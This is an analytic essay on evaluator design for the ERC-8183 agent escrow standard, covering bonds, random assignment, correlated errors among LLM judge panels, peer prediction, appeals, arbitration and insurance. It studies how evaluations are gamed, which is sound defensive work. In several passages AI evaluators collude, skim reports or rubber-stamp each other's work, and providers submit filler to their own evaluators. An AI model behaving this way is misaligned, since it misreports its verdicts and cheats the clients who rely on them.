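This is good evidence that auditors respond to who picks them, who pays them and whether anyone checks their work. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the changes took effect together. A pool that copies only the random assignment might not get the full improvement.

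Software evaluations are easier to repeat than smokestack readings, because emissions change from day to day, while the hash identifies the exact file the evaluator saw. If an evaluation costs 0.50 USDC, repeating one in five would add an average of 0.10 USDC to each job. However, the Gujarat teams could compare an auditor's reading with a second physical measurement, whereas a second evaluation of a market report produces another opinion. If both evaluators use similar models, they may make the same mistakes.

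The Gujarat auditors were also identifiable firms that needed to keep working in the state. An evaluator agent that loses its place in a pool can return under a new address, so the bond has to provide much of the deterrence that a licence and a name provided in Gujarat.

The bias also runs in a different direction. In Gujarat the audited plant chose the auditor, whereas under ERC-8183 the client chooses the evaluator, so the evaluator has an incentive to be too hard on the provider. Random assignment and a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict should still help, but here the provider would benefit most.

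### Random assignment in the ERC-8183 discussion

Demsys proposed a version of this in April 2026 in the thread on Crapis and colleagues' draft. Evaluators deposit the project's token, VRT, in a registry. If the client leaves the evaluator field empty, the contract draws an evaluator from the registry, and a larger deposit raises an evaluator's chance of being drawn. New evaluators have to wait one to thirty days before they can receive jobs. The registry can take an evaluator's deposit for "provably wrong calls".

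Random assignment of evaluators has the clearest benefit. A client that can't choose the evaluator can't appoint itself or an accomplice, and an evaluator gains nothing by pleasing a particular client. A provider that also owns an evaluator benefits only if the draw happens to select that evaluator. Demsys excludes the provider's and client's own addresses, redrawing up to five times if one is selected.

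The timing of the draw undermines some of this. Demsys assigns the evaluator when the client funds the job, so the provider knows who will judge the report before it starts writing. If a provider secretly holds 10% of the deposits, it can expect to get its own evaluator in about ten of every 100 jobs. It can submit filler for those ten and do honest work on the other ninety, without risking an honest evaluator seeing the filler. A provider can also use the time between the draw and submission to bribe an evaluator it doesn't control.

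Drawing the evaluator after the provider submits would close this gap. The client could name a contract as evaluator and have it draw the actual judge once the report's hash is on the ledger. A provider could still offer a bribe afterwards, but it would have to write the report without knowing whether the judge would take one.

Drawing evaluators at random also helps less when the pool is small. If the pool has only two members and one of them is the provider, the other always evaluates the work. In Demsys' tests, the same two outside evaluators took turns judging each other's work, according to the thread on Crapis and colleagues' draft. Evaluators in that position could trade approvals without paying each other, although nothing suggests that these two did.

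At an interest rate of 5% a year, leaving 5,000 USDC idle for the thirty-day warm-up period costs an attacker only about 21 USDC. The warm-up period mainly stops an attacker from joining the pool after seeing a tempting job, or from returning immediately after losing a bond. The system also has to keep the bond locked until someone has had time to check the verdict, or the evaluator can withdraw the money first.

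A bond in the project's own token is less dependable. If an evaluator deposits VRT worth 5,000 USDC and VRT's price falls by 60%, the bond is worth 2,000 USDC. With a 20% chance of punishment, it then deters only bribes worth less than 400 USDC.

No one has yet tested whether this design deters misconduct. When it announced the registry, Demsys acknowledged that it controlled both evaluators. It later gave outside evaluators their tokens for free, and anyone could claim up to 1,000 more at a time. A test using evaluators with nothing to lose can show that the software works, but not whether the bond would keep them honest. In May 2026, Demsys deployed a new version with "No staking required for now" while it prepared for an outside audit, according to the thread on Crapis and colleagues' draft. CardZero's live deployment on Base has no pool, because a single account that CardZero controls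 gives the verdicts.

### One owner behind two addresses

Random assignment, deposits and address checks can't reveal that two addresses have the same owner. Participants in the thread on Crapis and colleagues' draft suggested a standard function called `assessIndependence`, which would query an outside service for the probability that two addresses have different owners.

Such a service might look for addresses that received their first funds from the same wallet. In Demsys' test, this would have given the wrong answer. Demsys sent both outside evaluators the small amounts of ether they needed for transaction fees, so the evaluators could have appeared to belong to Demsys. A careful attacker could avoid detection by funding its two addresses from separate exchange accounts. Mao and colleagues suggest using trusted hardware to attest that evaluators are independent, but the hardware can prove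 only which program is running, not who receives the profits.

The alternative is to compensate the victim afterwards. *ERC-8210*, a draft standard under which agents set aside collateral for failed jobs, already covers disputes about evaluators. A proposal in its discussion would add a separate category, "RoleCollusion", because the job may complete without anyone raising a dispute when the provider and evaluator have the same owner. In the same discussion, Demsys reported that its registry now records the job number whenever it slashes an evaluator, so that a claim under *ERC-8210* can refer to the penalty, although someone still has to prove the case first.

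### Why evaluators might start rejecting everything

Sun and colleagues warn that if the system punishes false approvals but not false rejections, an evaluator can protect its bond by rejecting good work. Suppose the 1,000 USDC job has a bond of 5,000, a 20% chance that a false approval is punished, and a fee of 50 for approval. If the evaluator puts the probability that the report is bad at *p*, approving it earns 50 and costs an average of 1,000 × *p*. Approval pays only if *p* is below 5%, so an evaluator that is 90% sure the report is good would do better to reject it.

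Paying the same fee for both verdicts, as Demsys does, makes this problem worse if the system penalises only approvals. The evaluator then collects its fee either way but risks its bond only if it approves, so even slight doubt is a reason to reject. Demsys' reputation system encourages approval by giving evaluators a positive mark when they approve and none when they reject, but the value of a mark is hard to compare with that of a bond.

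Bonds also penalize honest mistakes, because a reviewer can't see whether an evaluator was bribed or wrong. In a market where half the submissions are bad, an evaluator with the error rates of Qwen3.5 9B in Sun and colleagues' experiment would falsely approve about 13% of all jobs. With the same bond and chance of punishment, those errors would cost it about 130 USDC per job on average, while its approval fees would bring in about 22. An honest evaluator of this quality could not afford to take part. Requiring a larger bond would deter more bribes but also drive away more honest evaluators.

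Some evaluators would rather not answer when they are unsure, but in Demsys' design, an evaluator that misses the deadline can also lose part of its deposit. In the thread on Crapis and colleagues' draft, Demsys asked whether the standard should let evaluators abstain. Another participant argued that the next evaluator would often face the same difficulty and abstain too, and that a small penalty for abstaining would encourage evaluators to avoid hard cases. Demsys agreed to keep only two verdicts, approval and rejection. Because Demsys' design penalizes both silence and false approvals, rejection is the only safe choice for an unsure evaluator.

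Punishing false rejections as well would remove the evaluator's bias toward rejecting. If both errors carry the same penalty and the same chance of punishment, and the fee doesn't depend on the verdict, the evaluator does best to approve whenever it thinks the report is more likely good than bad. However, to punish a false rejection, someone has to establish that the report was good enough, which for a subjective task is at least as hard as establishing that it was bad. The provider has the strongest reason to ask for that review, but ERC-8183 gives it no way to do so.

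## Panels of evaluators and the errors they share

A client can have several evaluators read the bicycle report and combine their votes into one verdict. Under ERC-8183, the job's evaluator would be a contract that counts the votes. A provider that wants a false approval then has to bribe or fool several evaluators, and one evaluator's mistake no longer decides the outcome by itself. A panel helps less if its evaluators tend to make the same mistakes.

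### The case for voting

Suppose seven evaluators each reach the wrong verdict 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one evaluator's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is wrong only when at least four of the seven are wrong. The probability of that is the sum of C(7, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(7−*k*) for *k* from 4 to 7, which is about 0.033, or 3%. A panel of three would be wrong about 10% of the time, and a panel of 21 about 0.1%.

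The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as voters are added. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. For example, seven independent evaluators that each approve 60% of bad reports would approve 71% of them by majority vote.

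### When evaluators make the same mistakes

The correlation between two evaluators' errors, ρ, is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always make the same ones. If each evaluator has an error rate of 20% and ρ = 0.5, one is wrong 60% of the time when the other is wrong, compared with 20% if their errors were independent.

Sun and colleagues use a formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent evaluators a panel is worth. For *n* evaluators whose errors all have the same pairwise correlation, the effective number is

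*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Seven evaluators with a pairwise error correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 7 / 4 = 1.75 independent evaluators. The effective number stays below 1/ρ, which is 2 here, however many evaluators the client adds.

If each evaluator has an error rate of *e*, below one half, the share of wrong votes has a variance of σ² = *e*(1 − *e*) / *n*_eff. Sun and colleagues adapt a 1992 result by Ladha to show that the majority is wrong with a probability of at most

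σ² / (σ² + (½ − *e*)²).

For the seven correlated evaluators, σ² is about 0.091 and the bound is about 50%. A client gains nothing from that guarantee, since a single evaluator is wrong only 20% of the time. The bound is also loose, since even for seven independent evaluators it gives 20%, when the true figure is 3%.

Suppose that in half of all cases the evaluators all rely on one shared source, such as the same web page, and it leads them to the wrong verdict in 20% of those cases. In the other half they judge independently, each with a 20% error rate. Each evaluator's overall error rate (*e*) is then 20%, and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5. The shared source makes the whole panel wrong in 10% of all cases, however many evaluators there are. In general, such a panel is wrong at least ρ × *e* of the time.

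| Evaluators | Effective number at ρ = 0.5 | Wrong majority if mistakes are independent | Wrong majority with the shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| 7 | 1.75 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| 21 | 1.91 | 0.1% | 10.0% |

A client can't rely on size alone to push a panel's error rate below ρ*e*, although other panels with the same *e* and ρ may have lower error rates.

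To estimate false approvals, a client has to measure *e* and ρ on bad work, including work that providers have designed to deceive. An invented source that fools one evaluator may fool the rest, so a correlation measured on ordinary mistakes could be much too low for deliberate deception.

### What happened when evaluators voted together

Sun and colleagues combined the verdicts from their HelpSteer2 experiment into panels. Qwen3.5 9B alone had approved 19 of the 72 inadequate answers. The researchers paired it with Google's Gemma 4 E4B and required both to approve. The pair approved 17 of the 19, and Gemma gave no usable verdict on the other two, so it rejected none of the inadequate answers that Qwen had approved.

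Adding a third model, Ministral 3 3B, had opposite effects depending on the voting rule. The last two columns compare each panel of three with the pair.

| Panel | Inadequate answers approved, of 72 | Adequate answers not approved | Answers without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Gemma, both must approve | 17 | | |
| With Ministral, all three must approve | 13 | More | More |
| With Ministral, two of three must approve | 34 | Fewer | Fewer |

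Under unanimity, a new member can only take approvals away. It also makes a missing vote more likely, which leaves the job pending until the client can take a refund. Under majority rule, two matching votes are enough, so one missing vote matters less, but two lenient models can outvote a strict one. Qwen had approved only two inadequate answers besides the 17, so Gemma and Ministral must have approved at least 15 of the additional 17 without Qwen's approval.

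Gemma must therefore have approved at least 32 of the 72 inadequate answers, far more than Qwen did. It caught none of Qwen's mistakes, perhaps partly because it is lenient and partly because both models miss the same problems. Sun and colleagues point out that separating these two causes would require a comparison with evaluators that approve answers just as often but independently.

Requiring unanimous approval hurts honest providers even if the evaluators' errors are independent. Two evaluators with Qwen3.5 9B's error rates would approve about 7% of bad reports, compared with 26% for a single evaluator, but they would also approve only 36% of good reports, compared with 60%. With three such evaluators, providers would be paid for only 22% of good reports.

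Sun and colleagues also tried every possible panel of one, three, five or seven of their eight local models. Under majority rule, the median panel approved 44 or 45 of the 72 inadequate answers at every size. Single models approved between 19 and 67, and panels of seven between 42 and 50. A large panel therefore protected the client from relying on the worst model, but it also did worse than the best model alone. Five of the eight models approved more than half of the inadequate answers on their own, so Condorcet's theorem gave no reason to expect larger panels to do better.

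### How often different models fail together

These models were small, but the stronger ones a client could use instead also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

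The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to judging a market report. They then subtracted the human ratings from the models' ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences correlated at about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because an unusually harsh human rating makes every model look too generous.

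An evaluator can also share mistakes with the provider. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the grader's own company or family. If the provider and the evaluator misremember Portugal's subsidies for electric bicycles in the same way, the evaluator will miss the error in the report.

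An evaluator has only two verdicts to choose from, so two evaluators that are both wrong about the same work will agree. A panel helps less the more often this happens. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured shared errors among nine models from seven companies, using 1,000 items per task. In the main task, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges.

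| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sentences, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Comparing two sentences, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the more plausible explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best judge slightly understates the value of panels, since a client can learn which judge is best only by testing all of them on work with known answers. In the first task, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel beat a randomly chosen judge by more than four percentage points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely improved on a simple majority. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

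In Kohli's first task, all nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. When the judges disagreed, the majority was right only 63% of the time. A client could therefore have someone else look at the report when the judges disagree, but agreement does not prove that the report is sound.

Average correlation does not show how often an entire panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them (5.2%), so no voting rule could have selected the right answer to those problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would be wrong on only 2.1%. Because 17 is a small number of cases, the true rate could plausibly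 be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

At least one model on a panel usually answers correctly, but the majority can still be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, while the majority was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%.

### Does it help to mix companies?

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing evaluators from different companies reduces shared errors. Chen found that a varied group of models beat repeated answers from a single model of similar quality. But in each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number to 1.9.

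A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, helps explain why the benefit is small. If two evaluators approve bad work at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they both approve it at a rate of

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two evaluators each approve 26% of bad reports and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both approve the same bad report 13.7% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 11.8%. Halving each evaluator's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 5.8%.

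Gorbett and colleagues observed the same drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, when they paired models from different families. They read the models' judgements from internal activations rather than written answers. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with that reading method but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A client choosing a second evaluator would probably do better to look first for accuracy and then for a different company.

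The researchers also describe a way to catch some shared mistakes without knowing the truth. The client asks each evaluator about a claim and its opposite, for example whether the report's market shares add up to more than 100%, and whether they add up to 100% or less. If two evaluators accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. The test misses evaluators that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. In the experiments, it caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers, after the researchers corrected for a general tendency to answer yes.

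### A three-model evaluator for ERC-8183

ThoughtProof, which develops evaluators, described a working panel in the discussion thread on Crapis and colleagues' draft. Its program sends the job description and the deliverable to Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek at the same time. In one test, two models confirmed the work and the third rejected it for insufficient evidence. That gave a score of 0.667, below the required 0.700, so the program called `reject`.

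The score appears to be the share of models that approve. If so, a threshold of 0.70 requires all three models to agree, while at 0.60 the same job would have passed on a two-to-one vote. In Sun and colleagues' panel of three, requiring a majority instead of unanimity raised false approvals from 13 to 34. ThoughtProof uses 0.60 for low-stakes work such as blog posts, 0.70 by default, and 0.80 for medical or legal work, and calls these thresholds "pragmatic starting points, not empirically calibrated".

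The number of models depends on the amount in escrow. A data query worth $0.10 gets two cheap models, which cost about $0.001 in total, and a $10,000 contract gets four or five, including some of the strongest available. At the default threshold, one dissenting vote is enough to reject a job evaluated by two or three models, but not one evaluated by four or five. A client can set a higher threshold so that a single dissent is enough on the larger panels too.

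ThoughtProof later added a separate check before rejections, with a higher threshold than for approvals, because a rejection under ERC-8183 is final. This gives honest providers some protection from rejection when the panel is unsure. But a split panel might then meet neither threshold, and if nobody resolves the tie before the deadline, the client can still take a refund.

Using three companies' models does not make the votes independent, because all three read the same description and deliverable. If they check the same false web page, they may all make the same mistake. The test shows that the program can record a verdict on the blockchain when the models disagree, but ThoughtProof's account does not establish whether the rejected work was bad.

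### Paying evaluators for matching verdicts

A panel also gives the client a second verdict to compare with the first. Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, uses such comparisons to reward careful work when nobody knows the right answer. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains, it pays each participant according to how well its report predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer. Under certain assumptions, honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain by being dishonest if everyone else is honest.

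The simplest version, which *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) calls output agreement, pays two evaluators a fixed amount each if their verdicts match and nothing if they don't. Suppose half of all market reports are bad, and an evaluator that reads a report carefully judges it correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other evaluator. Reading costs 0.50 USDC, and each evaluator receives 5 USDC if the verdicts match. If both read the report, they agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and each earns an average of 3.40 − 0.50 = 2.90 USDC. The table gives one evaluator's average profit for each combination of strategies.

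| | The other reads and reports honestly | The other approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports honestly | 2.90 | 2.00 |
| Approves everything without reading | 2.50 | 5.00 |

An evaluator earns more by being honest if the other evaluator is honest. But if the other approves everything, the evaluator earns more by doing the same, and both then earn far more than they would by reading the reports. Approving everything is an equilibrium because neither evaluator can gain by changing its behaviour alone, and it is called uninformative because their verdicts contain no information about the reports.

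Later versions subtract the agreement expected by chance, which they estimate from how often each evaluator approves other reports. Two evaluators that approve everything always agree, but their expected chance agreement is also 100%, so they earn 5 × (1 − 1) = 0. Two honest evaluators agree 68% of the time and would agree by chance half the time, so they earn 5 × (0.68 − 0.50) = 0.90 USDC each, or 0.40 after the cost of reading. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) describes one such method, which guarantees that honest reporting pays more than any strategy that skips the work.

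That guarantee fails if evaluators can agree on something that is easier to observe than quality. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students who grade each other's essays by length or grammatical errors. Suppose half of the market reports exceed twenty pages, and both evaluators approve exactly those. They always agree, though by chance they would agree only half the time, and each earns 2.50 USDC without reading the reports. Gao and colleagues prove that a scheme cannot guarantee that honesty is the most profitable equilibrium for everyone if it uses only the evaluators' verdicts and requires no prior knowledge of their information.

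### When agreement takes no effort

Evaluators built on the same model can agree without settling on a rule. Suppose two operators each save money by giving the model only the report's title and first page. If they use the same prompt and turn off random variation, the two copies will return the same verdict every time. The payment scheme would reward them for agreeing, although neither had read the growth forecast.

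*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) assumes that the models' reports are independent once the truth is fixed, which rules out shared errors. It justifies this by noting that the models run separately, but Kohli's nine judges also ran separately, and their errors were still correlated. Agents can also learn to approve each other's work without checking it. In *PROVE* (2026), two agents that work together for a long time learn to do this because it earns them the highest reward.

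*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial remedy for human workers secretly copying a chatbot's answers. The person paying for the work asks a chatbot the same questions and rewards workers only for agreement with each other that the chatbot's answers don't explain. Workers who only copy the chatbot then earn close to nothing. In an escrow, the client could run a cheap model on the first page of each report and pay evaluators only for agreement that the model's answers don't explain. This works less well if the evaluators skim with a different model, or if reading carefully rarely changes an AI evaluator's first impression.

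Peer prediction has worked in training, where the participants are models under the trainer's control. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score an answer by how much it helps a third model predict another participant's answer. They used these scores to retrain a model that had learned to deceive, and it recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even though the predicting model was about sixty times smaller. Their proofs assume each participant has a single private answer to report or distort, so they don't cover evaluators that can choose between reading carefully and skimming.

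Peer prediction also does little to prevent bribery. In the example with the 5 USDC payment, an evaluator that has read a report and found it bad expects an honest peer to reject it 68% of the time. Approving the report lowers the chance of a match to 32% and costs the evaluator an average of 1.80 USDC. The provider has 94 USDC at stake, so it could easily cover that loss with a bribe.

Gao and colleagues recommend comparing evaluators with a trusted reviewer instead of with each other. The reviewer judges a random sample of jobs, and the client pays evaluators for matching those verdicts and a fixed fee for the unchecked jobs. Suppose the reviewer is always right and checks one report in ten, and a match earns 20 USDC. Reading the report raises an evaluator's chance of a match from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 0.60 USDC per job, slightly more than the 0.50 it costs. This gain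 doesn't depend on what the other evaluators do, so they can't profit by agreeing on page counts or running the same model. Gao and colleagues show that this simpler scheme needs fewer trusted reviews than the peer-prediction methods they examined.

For the bicycle report, the trusted reviewer would probably be a human expert. Arnal and colleagues' experts needed 50 minutes per response. At 60 USDC an hour, a review of that length would cost 50 USDC, so checking one report in ten would add about 5 USDC to the average cost of a job, as much as the evaluator's fee.

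## Silent evaluators, wrong verdicts and appeals

Under ERC-8183, if the evaluator never answers, anyone can send the 100 USDC back to the client once the deadline has passed. An honest provider therefore depends on an answer it cannot compel, and it cannot appeal a wrong rejection.

### When nobody answers

An evaluator can fall silent unintentionally if its server is down or its model fails to give a usable verdict, as sometimes happened in Sun and colleagues' HelpSteer2 experiment.

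A client can also pay the evaluator to do nothing. The client gets the same refund as it would by paying for a false rejection, and there is no verdict or stated reason to examine later. Crapis and colleagues suggest that reputation systems treat an expired job as neutral or mildly negative, either for the client because it didn't evaluate or for the provider because it didn't submit. They don't suggest marking down a separate evaluator, even though its silence may have caused the expiry.

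The opposite default is to pay unless someone objects within a set time, known as a challenge window. BNB Chain's evaluator contract works this way, with a three-day window. The provider no longer needs a response from anyone to get paid, but the client has to check every report in time. If the client's agent is offline for those three days, the provider is paid the same for a blank page as for a good report. According to Sun and colleagues, such a system relies on an honest challenger that is online, has money to challenge with and can recognise bad work.

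Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports go unreviewed past the deadline, and 10 of those 50 are bad. Refunding clients by default would deny providers their fees for 40 good reports, while paying providers by default would charge clients for 10 bad ones. Paying by default does less damage as long as most unreviewed work is good.

That share would change once providers noticed that many jobs went unchecked. If clients check only four jobs in ten, a provider that sends filler still gets paid for the other six. Under the refund default, the client is tempted instead, because it can read the report and still get its 100 USDC back if the evaluator misses the deadline.

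Challenge windows suit AI agents in that an agent can check for new submissions every few minutes. They are less suitable for subjective tasks. To object to a weak growth forecast, for example, the client must first judge the report or pay someone else to, which is the work it wanted an evaluator to do.

### What the contract lets an evaluator do

The document-hash test described earlier also shows how much a provider depends on the evaluator's cooperation. Sun and colleagues scripted seven pre-deadline cases for each of four documents. In four cases, the provider's submission was correct, and the evaluator approved it, tried to approve it twice, rejected it or stayed silent. In the other three, the input or the hash was wrong, and the evaluator tried to approve the submission anyway. The researchers ran the resulting 16 correct and 12 incorrect submissions with three kinds of evaluator.

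| Evaluator | Incorrect submissions paid, of 12 | Correct submissions paid, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| An account that decides freely | 12 | 8 |
| A contract that checks the hash, which only the evaluator's operator can call | 0 | 8 |
| The same contract, which the provider can call too | 0 | 16 |

The check stopped every wrongful payment, but it didn't help honest providers when only the operator could start it, because the operator could withhold payment by doing nothing.

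The researchers told the evaluator to misbehave, so the 12 out of 12 result shows what the evaluator's authority permits but doesn't measure how often real evaluators abuse it. The tasks were also purely objective.

The pattern was the same when AI agents did the work. With a silent operator, the escrow paid for none of 64 correct outputs if only the operator could approve them, and for all 64 if the provider could call the check. The provider still had to act in time, because neither checking contract verified anything after the deadline. None of the 12 late cases in either version led to a payment.

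The provider of the bicycle report has no such contract to call. It would need the right to call a second judge.

### Guarantee closure

These tests belong to a broader criterion that Sun and colleagues call guarantee closure. A job meets it if every guarantee the job needs has a source and every later decision that relies on a guarantee actually uses it.

When a job pays for sorting a list, something has to check that the list is in order, and the payment has to depend on the result. The workflow has a hole if nothing checks the list, and a break if the escrow pays regardless of what the check finds. A guarantee is unestablished if nobody has shown whether it holds. A lone evaluator that may stay silent also counts as a hole, because an honest provider has no sure way to get its work accepted.

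The researchers applied this to eight simulated workflows, which differed in whether payment required only an authorisation or also a valid approval, whether the task was objective or subjective, and whether one system or two handled verification and payment. Each workflow needed seven to ten guarantees, 68 in total, such as that the provider is paid on time or that others can check the record. They then added repairs so that payment required an approval that matched the task and the output, providers could call the objective check themselves, and the system recorded enough for others to replay each decision.

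| | Before the repairs | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 9 | 16 |
| Unestablished | 38 | 40 |
| Holes | 18 | 12 |
| Breaks | 3 | 0 |

Eight of the 12 remaining holes concern late payment. For example, if the evaluator approved good work but attached the wrong task to the approval, the payment step correctly refused the approval, and no valid one followed in time. The other four are in the subjective workflows, where only the chosen evaluator can approve. Letting the provider call the check can't close these holes because subjective workflows have no check to call.

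No one has shown that the 40 unestablished guarantees hold, though some may hold in practice. The table is not a score for ERC-8183, since the workflows were simulations. But Sun and colleagues separately examined 12 real systems and proposals, and found that neither ERC-8183 nor Virtuals ACP gives a provider an established route to acceptance when the evaluator refuses. They gave partial credit to a proposal by the crypto exchange OKX that releases the money after a dispute window.

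### Juries with money at stake

Kleros, the blockchain arbitration service, can act as a second judge if the parties agree to this beforehand. If one of them contests an outcome, they pay the jurors' fees and upload their evidence. Kleros then draws a small jury, often of three, from people who have deposited its token, PNK. Jurors whose votes match the final result share the fees and part of the other jurors' deposits. The losing side can appeal to a new jury with twice as many members plus one, so three jurors become seven and then 15. Because each juror is paid, each round costs more than twice as much as the last. A first round usually takes days, and a case with several appeals can take weeks.

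To use Kleros under ERC-8183, the client would name a contract as the evaluator, and the contract would wait for the jury's ruling before calling `complete` or `reject`. The dispute has to come before that call, because a rejection is final.

Kleros jurors earn money by agreeing with each other, so, like evaluators under peer prediction, they may be tempted to skim the report. Kleros also can't detect whether a juror pasted the twenty-page report into a chatbot instead of reading it. Jurors who do this could reintroduce the errors that the models share.

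The best-known attack on such juries is a bribe that the briber may never have to pay. Suppose a juror earns 50 USDC for voting with the majority and loses 20 for voting against it. A dishonest provider locks money in a contract that promises 75 USDC to any juror who votes for the provider and ends up in the minority.

| | The provider wins | The provider loses |
|---|---|---|
| Juror votes for the provider | 50 | 75 − 20 = 55 |
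| Juror votes against the provider | −20 | 50 |

A juror who cares only about money does better by voting for the provider, whatever the other jurors do. If they all reason this way, the provider wins unanimously and owes nobody the 75 USDC. Appeals are the main defence, because a larger jury can overturn the result, and the provider then has to offer the bribe to more jurors and show that it has the money to pay them.

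### Votes by token holders

On UMA, another blockchain service, someone proposes an answer to a question, such as whether an event took place, and posts a bond. The answer stands unless somebody disputes it with an equal bond within a challenge window, often two hours. If someone does, holders of UMA's token vote, and larger stakes carry more weight. They take about a day to submit hidden votes and another to reveal them. The losing side forfeits its bond, part of which goes to the winner.

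Most questions never reach a vote, and the system is fast and cheap when nobody objects. But disputes are expensive for small jobs. Polymarket, a prediction market that uses UMA to settle bets, has typically required a bond of 750 USDC. An escrow could set a lower bond, but a provider contesting a 100 USDC refund would still be asking thousands of strangers to assess a report on electric bicycles. These voters have little to gain from reading the report, and voting with the expected majority is safer.

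Two Polymarket disputes in 2025 show how such votes can go wrong. In March, UMA's voters decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries had not yet signed one. About $7 million had been traded on the question. Traders who examined the votes traced about a quarter of them to one holder with three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome contradicted its users' expectations but gave no refunds.

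The second dispute was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit before July. Many news outlets had described his outfit at a NATO summit as a suit, but the voters settled the market as "No". More than $200 million had been traded on the market.

The minerals vote raised the problem of concentrated power, because someone who holds enough tokens can sway a result and may have bet on it. The suit vote would have been difficult even with honest voters, because the market's rules didn't define a suit precisely enough. A client that asks for a "thorough" report creates the same problem, and adding voters doesn't solve it.

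### Windows and arbiters in the Agentic Settlement Protocol

No single default suits every kind of purchase. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026), a draft from the company XDC AI, matches the default to how well anyone can verify delivery. The seller's offer states which rule applies, so the buyer's agent can check it before signing.

| What triggers payment | Time to challenge | Typical purchases |
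|---|---|---|
| An outcome visible on the blockchain | None | Digital assets |
| A signed receipt that the buyer can compare with the seller's records | For example, 24 hours | Shipped orders, flights |
| The seller's own statement | For example, 72 hours | Services performed on site, invoices |
| The buyer's acceptance or an arbiter's ruling | Until the ruling | Freelance work |

Under the second and third rules, the escrow pays the seller immediately, and the buyer can present evidence to an arbiter during the window. BNB Chain's contract keeps the money until the window closes. Paying first is better for the seller's cash flow, but the escrow then no longer holds the money for a refund. Under the draft, refunds come first from the seller's account, then from reserves and payments held back from the seller, and finally from a pool that the operator funds. The operator must have capital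 and the trust of both sides, and it has to limit how much it could owe at once.

The bicycle report falls under the last rule, so neither side gets the money until the client accepts the work or an arbiter rules. The arbiter can order a partial refund, which ERC-8183 doesn't allow. However, the payment stays on hold while it awaits a ruling, and if the hold expires first, the client can reclaim the money, just as when an evaluator stays silent under ERC-8183.

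The arbiter is optional and can be a person, a company or a contract, so the cost depends on what the parties choose. Nobody has yet measured how the design performs. Mohammadkhani and colleagues plan a first version that handles only purchases with a receipt the buyer can check, and leave arbitration of subjective work for later. They also note that the end of the refund window doesn't cancel any refund the law requires.

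### Insurance

An insurer can compensate whoever suffers from a wrong outcome, as an alternative to reversing it. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for this. Bryan Lim of Virtuals co-wrote both the paper and ERC-8183.

The insurance covers money a client hands over for the agent to use, such as the 1,000 USDC in the currency-exchange example. An ERC-8183 refund doesn't return this money. The provider asks an insurer to cover the job, and the insurer quotes a premium and says how much collateral the provider must lock. If both sides accept, the client releases the 1,000 USDC and the provider makes the exchange. An evaluator then decides whether the job failed in a way the policy covers. If it did, the client files a claim and the insurer pays up to the agreed limit.

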